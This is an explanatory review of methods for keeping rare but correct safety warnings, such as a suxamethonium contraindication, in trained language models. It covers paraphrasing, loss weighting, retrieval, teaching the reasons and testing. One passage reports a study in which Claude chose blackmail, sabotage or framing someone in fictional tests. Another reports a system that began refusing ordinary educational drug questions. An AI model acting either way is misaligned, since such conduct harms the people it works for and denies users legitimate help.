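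GPT-5.4's labels matched 96.4% of the existing ones. Radiologists reviewed a sample of the disagreements and supported the model's label in 72 of 97 cases. For enlarged lymph nodes, the category with the most disagreement, they supported it in 91 of 99. The model was therefore a good guide to where the errors were, but automatically replacing the existing labels with its own would have made about a quarter of those in the general sample worse. A majority vote among three language models matched radiologists' labels better than GPT-5.4 alone. The check could not detect mistakes in the radiology reports, because nobody compared the reports with the scans.

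*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* also describes using a language model to direct human reviewers to the examples most likely to be wrong, which reduced the cost of review without lowering its quality. In the invented dataset of a million examples, the filter flagged 19,490, less than 2% of the data. If experts reviewed those and recognized 90% of the 600 rare correct cases among them, 540 would return to the training set. Experts can also disagree about labels, as the radiologists did in Holste and colleagues' pruning study.

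An automatic checker's positive labels are less reliable when what it is checking for is rare. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) simulates how errors in language-model labels distort tests of diagnostic models, using 10,000 cases and disease rates from 10% to 90%. If a language model correctly labels 95% of patients with a disease and 95% of those without it, about a third of its positive labels are wrong when the disease rate is 10%. A perfect diagnostic model tested against those labels would seem to miss about a third of the patients with the disease.

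At a rate of one in a thousand, as in the earlier example of a rare disease, about 500 of the 509 positive labels among the 10,000 patients would be wrong. Training on all 509 would teach a model mostly errors, but deleting them would remove nearly every true case. An expert who read those 509 reports could find nearly all of the ten true cases without reading the other 9,491.

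## Ways to keep rare cases while limiting memorization

A rare correct warning that survives filtering can still be lost in training. Pretraining on public data before private fine-tuning, memorization sinks, and expert review of doubtful examples each help with part of the problem. Developers can also add more versions of a warning, give it more weight, increase the pressure to memorize, keep it outside the model, or teach the reasons behind it.

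### More versions of the same warning

The most direct remedy is to add differently worded examples of the rare warning. Developers can look for independent reports of the same danger, or have a person or a language model write new versions of the warning they have. Copying the text would be easier, but it mainly increases verbatim memorization.

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches by teaching invented facts to Qwen3, a family of open language models. Most of the facts contradicted what the models already knew, as a rare warning does. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. Some models trained repeatedly on one statement of each fact, in two formats. Others trained on 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, practical consequences and contrasts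 with the ordinary rule.

The models trained on repeated statements could often state a fact without being able to use it. When asked whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen, a model might reply only that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C. Counting such replies as correct raised accuracy by 26 to 28 percentage points for these models, and by 3 to 4 points for models trained on varied examples. Longer training on the repeated statement did not consistently improve the model's use of the fact.

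The researchers then taught a model twenty facts in sequence. At the end, it answered 46% of questions about the earlier facts correctly if every fact had come with varied examples, and 1% if every fact had come as a repeated statement. A separate test showed that retention depended on the later training data. Models kept 44% to 48% accuracy on a fact when the next ten facts came with varied examples, and 8% to 9% when they did not, regardless of how the models had learned the first fact. A model could therefore forget a carefully rewritten warning if the developer later fine-tunes the model on repetitive text.

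In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) worked in a setting closer to pretraining. They used 36 documents that the models had not seen, including 12 medical case reports, and rewrote each as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a page of questions and answers. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model after 100 training steps. Each condition used the same amount of text about the documents. The second column measures how well the model predicted facts in nearly their original wording. Numbers closer to zero are better.

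| Training text | Log probability of near-original wording | Factual questions right | Inference questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −16.3 | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Original, repeated | −10.0 | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Original and nine paraphrases | −10.3 | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Original, paraphrases and rewritten versions | −9.6 | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Rewritten versions only | −12.0 | 42.3% | 50.9% |

The model in the last row predicted the original wording less well than the model trained on repetition, but it answered more questions. This is close to what a developer wants for a warning in a private document, although log probability does not directly measure recitation.

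Plain paraphrases helped only with small training batches and in models with at least 7 billion parameters. Under those conditions, repeating the original stopped helping after about 20 exposures and then did harm, while paraphrases kept helping until about 40. The quality of the model that wrote the new versions made little difference, though Lee and colleagues warn that this may not hold in highly specialized fields.

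Rewritten versions of a claim make it easier to learn but, unlike independent reports, add no evidence that it is true. A careless rewrite of the suxamethonium warning could extend it to all muscle relaxants. Each version made from one patient's note also weakens that patient's privacy guarantee, just as a copy would.

### Giving rare examples more weight

Developers can also leave the data alone and make rare examples count for more. A common version weights each example by how rare its label is:

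$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_{y_i}\,\ell_i,\qquad w_y=\frac{n}{C\,n_y}$$

Here ℓ_i is the model's loss on example i, n is the number of examples, C is the number of labels and n_y is the number of examples with label y. In the anaesthetic dataset, 10,000 records are labelled "suitable" and two are labelled "do not give". The weights are about 0.5 for each "suitable" record and 2,500 for each "do not give" record, so each warning counts as much as 5,000 routine records.

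Weighting an example more heavily matters most when something keeps the model from fitting it. In the simplified model of weight decay used earlier to explain pruning, a feature found in one record out of 10,000 raised the probability of that record's label to 84%. Multiplying the record's loss by 100 raises that probability to 99.5%. A network that already fits every example gains much less, because 100 times a loss near zero is still near zero.

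The same weight also amplifies labeling errors that the other records would otherwise outweigh. Suppose a third "do not give" label is wrongly attached to the record of a healthy adult considered for suxamethonium, while 5,000 similar records have the opposite label. Without weighting, a model that matches the frequencies gives "do not give" a probability of 0.02%. With three warnings in the data, each counts 3,333 times as much as a routine record, and the probability rises to 40%.

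Another approach is to minimize the loss of the worst-off group:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;L_g(\theta)$$

θ stands for the model's parameters and L_g is the average loss in group g. Training concentrates on whichever group currently has the highest loss. This can protect a small group that an overall average would neglect, but the developer has to define the groups in advance, and wrong labels can keep a group's loss high. If 30% of a group's labels are randomly flipped between two options, a model that doesn't memorize them cannot bring its average loss below 0.61. A rare group with correct labels might reach 0.1, and training would then keep working on the noisy group. Extra weight is safer for warnings that someone has already checked.

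### A dial for memorization

Zhang and Emami designed Memory Dial to change how strongly a model is pushed to memorize, while holding its data and design fixed. The training loss is a mixture:

$$L=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{standard}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{sharp}}$$

The sharpened loss exaggerates the differences between the model's raw scores by dividing them by a temperature of 0.1 before converting them to probabilities. Training is ordinary at α = 0, and raising α adds pressure to memorize.

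Zhang and Emami explain the effect as a reinforcement of predictions that are already fairly confident. Their formula for the gradient implies nearly the reverse, as these values for a choice between two labels show:

| Current probability of the training label | Push from standard loss | Push from sharpened loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 10 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 9.8 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| 95% | 0.05 | almost 0 |

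The sharpened loss changes the model strongly while the training label scores below a competing label, and hardly at all once the training label scores higher. This helps the model learn a warning that contradicts the usual pattern, but it equally helps the model learn a mislabeled record or a private detail.

In the main experiments, the researchers trained six language models, with 82 million to 27 billion parameters, on data that included repeated copies of 50 questions and answers from each of five benchmarks. In all 30 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy on the inserted questions rose with α, while accuracy on the held-out questions barely changed. For GPT-2 Small on a set of science questions, raising α from 0 to 0.6 increased accuracy from 63.5% to 73.2% on inserted questions and from 63.2% to 64.8% on held-out ones. Elsewhere, the paper gives 45.8% as the starting accuracy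 on the same held-out questions, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than the exact levels. Raising α also made the model's outputs more repetitive.

The evidence on rare text is more limited. For passages that occurred once, with no insertion, the average loss fell from 3.42 to 2.94 as α rose to 0.6. If that is a loss per token, as its size suggests, the typical probability of each correct token rose from about 3% to 5%, which is still too low for reliable recall. In a separate test, rare sequences remained harder to recall than frequent ones, but "rare" there meant passages made up of uncommon words, not necessarily passages that seldom appeared.

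Memory Dial applies one setting, α, to all the training text. A developer could set α separately for each document, with a high value for reviewed warnings and zero for patients' notes, but Zhang and Emami did not test this. Other methods store different kinds of content in different parts of the model. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) describes a language model with a separate bank of parameters for long-tail knowledge, from which it fetches the parts relevant to each input. The AI company Anthropic has studied a method that confines knowledge with both beneficial and harmful uses to modules that developers can switch off. Either design might let a developer keep warnings apart from private details, but someone would still have to sort the text first and split any note that contains both.

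### Facts that are stored but hard to recall

Stronger memorization is the wrong remedy if the model has stored a fact but fails to produce it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the article text that preceded it, then checked whether the model could answer questions about the fact without that text.

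Gemini-3-Pro had stored 94.5% of facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% from the most-visited. It could recall 63.3% of the stored facts from the least-visited pages and 84.6% from the most-visited. Letting the model reason before answering raised recall of the obscure facts by 20.1 percentage points and of the popular ones by 11.3. This is easy to try for rare warnings because it requires no new training. But even an obscure Wikipedia fact has probably appeared in many copies of the site, so these results don't show that models store facts from a single record.

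### Looking the warning up

A model doesn't have to memorize a warning that it can look up. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system finds relevant passages in a collection of documents and adds them to the model's prompt. A hospital could keep rare warnings in a reviewed reference that omits patients' names, and correct a warning by editing the reference instead of retraining the model.

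Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *LABEL*, show why retrieval is attractive for drug information. They compared each of 574 drugs' approved uses with its own contraindications, so that a drug's fame could not affect the comparison. Wikipedia articles named 20% of the uses and 10% of the contraindications, whereas official American drug labels covered the two about equally. As the Qwen2.5 language model grew from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, its accuracy without retrieval rose by 18.3 points on uses but only 5 points on contraindications, where it stayed close to chance. When given a passage that stated the answer, models used both kinds of fact equally well. Looking up safety questions in the official labels raised accuracy by 15.8 points when the label contained the fact.

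Retrieval also helps with unusual patients. In *When Cases Get Rare*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 639 questions from published reports of cases that ordinary guidelines don't cover. GPT-5.2 answered 56% correctly without retrieval and up to 82% with retrieved reports. The collection it searched contained the reports used to write the questions, but a hospital facing a new reaction could not count on having a matching report. Models still made many errors even when the researchers put the right report in the prompt.

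The search itself often fails on rare material. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) notes that systems that search by similarity of meaning do much worse than keyword search on simple questions about particular people, places and things. These systems generalize mainly to common ones. In *SNOMED CT Concept Recommendation from Masked Clinical Context* (2026), a system had to suggest the medical term missing from a patient's note. The right term was among its first ten suggestions 44% of the time when that term had appeared in more than ten earlier notes, but only 8% of the time when it had appeared in one or two. Adding retrieval did not improve either figure.

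Irrelevant passages can also make answers worse. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), 18 medical experts checked how two older models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, used retrieved text. Only 22% of the passages were relevant, and GPT-4o used about half of the relevant ones. Retrieval reduced the factual accuracy of answers by up to 6%. Removing irrelevant passages and rewriting the search query turned this loss into a gain on the harder benchmarks.

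An average gain can hide such damage. *ChronoMedKG* (2026) introduced a database of when the signs of diseases appear and tested it with three models on 147 questions each. Retrieval corrected about 50 of the 89 answers the models had got wrong, but the total number of right answers rose by only about ten, so about 40 answers that had been right must have become wrong.

Conflicting entries in a reference are another problem, because a model's answer can depend on their order. Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, gave six models one correct and one contradictory medical document, and between 11% and 25% of the answers changed when the order was reversed. If a reference contained both the true suxamethonium warning and the false rocuronium warning, the model would have to choose between them, so reviewers need to resolve such conflicts beforehand.

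For a short list of dangerous combinations, developers can replace the search with a fixed rule that runs whenever a particular drug comes up. *MDIA* (2026), a system for answering clinicians' questions, includes a small table of such rules. One entry pairs suxamethonium with high blood potassium, another reason to avoid the drug. The table worked as a check on writing tasks, but when the developers applied it to every task, the system's score fell by 13.8 points on a sample of 50. The model had started refusing educational questions that merely mentioned a drug.

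Each step of a lookup has to succeed. If a reference contains 95% of the warnings a hospital needs, the search finds 80% of those, and the model follows 90% of the ones it receives, patients benefit from about 68% of the warnings. A model that had learned some of the warnings during training could catch part of the rest.

### Teaching the reasons

Safety training for language models offers some evidence that explanations carry over to new situations better than examples of correct behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) used fictional tests in which Anthropic's model Claude could reach a goal by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 chose such actions 22% of the time.

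They first trained it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, and the rate fell only to 15%. When the assistant's responses also discussed the ethical reasons for its choice, the rate fell to about 3%. A dataset of 3 million tokens, in which a user faced an ethical problem and the assistant gave thoughtful advice, then matched the improvement from about 85 million tokens of dilemmas resembling the test. The resulting model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. The quality of the responses mattered a great deal. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote them to fit Anthropic's statement of its values, the rate was 19%.

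Including the reason for a warning can help in a similar way. A model that has learned why family history matters and which drugs trigger malignant hyperthermia can also answer questions about a patient whose cousin had the reaction, or one about to receive an inhaled anaesthetic. Lee and colleagues found that adding background knowledge to the training data helped models draw inferences from new documents, but it did not consistently help more than extra paraphrases when the total amount of text was held constant.

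But the analogy with rare facts is limited. Claude could learn an ethical principle from thousands of dilemmas rather than a single record, whereas a model cannot infer from a principle which batch of a drug someone stored incorrectly. A model trained on a wrong reason could also make the same error about every drug the reason seems to cover. Kutasov and colleagues do not fully understand why their methods work, and they tested a limited set of scenarios on a few models from one company.

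One of their findings does concern facts directly. Claude learned the content of Anthropic's statement better from ordinary documents than from conversations with the same information. They suspect that such conversations may also teach the assistant to make things up. If the same is true for medicine, developers should put a new warning in something like a reference article and use conversations to teach the model how to apply it.

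### Testing for rare failures

Average accuracy barely changes when a model loses its rare warnings, so a test of any of these remedies needs to score a set of rare cases separately.

A set made up only of rare cases would reward a model that warns about everything. To prevent this, each rare case needs near-identical ordinary ones that differ in a single important detail. The comparison of uses and contraindications within each drug by Rayeed and colleagues follows a similar logic. For suxamethonium, a matched set could contain the same patient three times:

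| How the model behaves | Family history of malignant hyperthermia, suxamethonium | Family history of colour blindness, suxamethonium | Family history of malignant hyperthermia, rocuronium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "suitable" | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Always warns | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Warns whenever malignant hyperthermia comes up | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Warns about suxamethonium for any family history | Right | Wrong | Right |
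| Applies the warning correctly | Right | Right | Right |

Only the last model gets all three right, so the score should count complete sets.

The training data may include the warning, but developers need to keep the test questions out of it and out of any other material they use to improve the model. In experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, training on cases similar to the test raised the test score, but results on the broader audit did not improve as much. Lee, Zhang and colleagues changed details such as a patient's age and added irrelevant illnesses, while keeping the correct answer the same. O'Neill and colleagues asked models to apply a fact and combine it with other knowledge, which exposed failures that simple recall questions missed.

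A perfect score still leaves room for failures. If a model fails at a rate p, the chance of no failures in 300 independent trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At p = 1% this is about 5%:

$$(1-0.01)^{300}\approx 0.049$$

Zero failures in 300 trials rule out only failure rates above about 1%, with 95% confidence. For n trials, the limit is about 3/n, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

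Those trials must be independent and resemble the cases the model will be used for. Three hundred questions about 30 warnings, ten for each, may amount to little more than 30 trials if the model gets all ten right or all ten wrong depending on whether it retained the warning. Zero failures would then rule out only failure rates above about 10%. To estimate how often a model loses warnings, a developer learns more by testing another warning than by rewording the same question.
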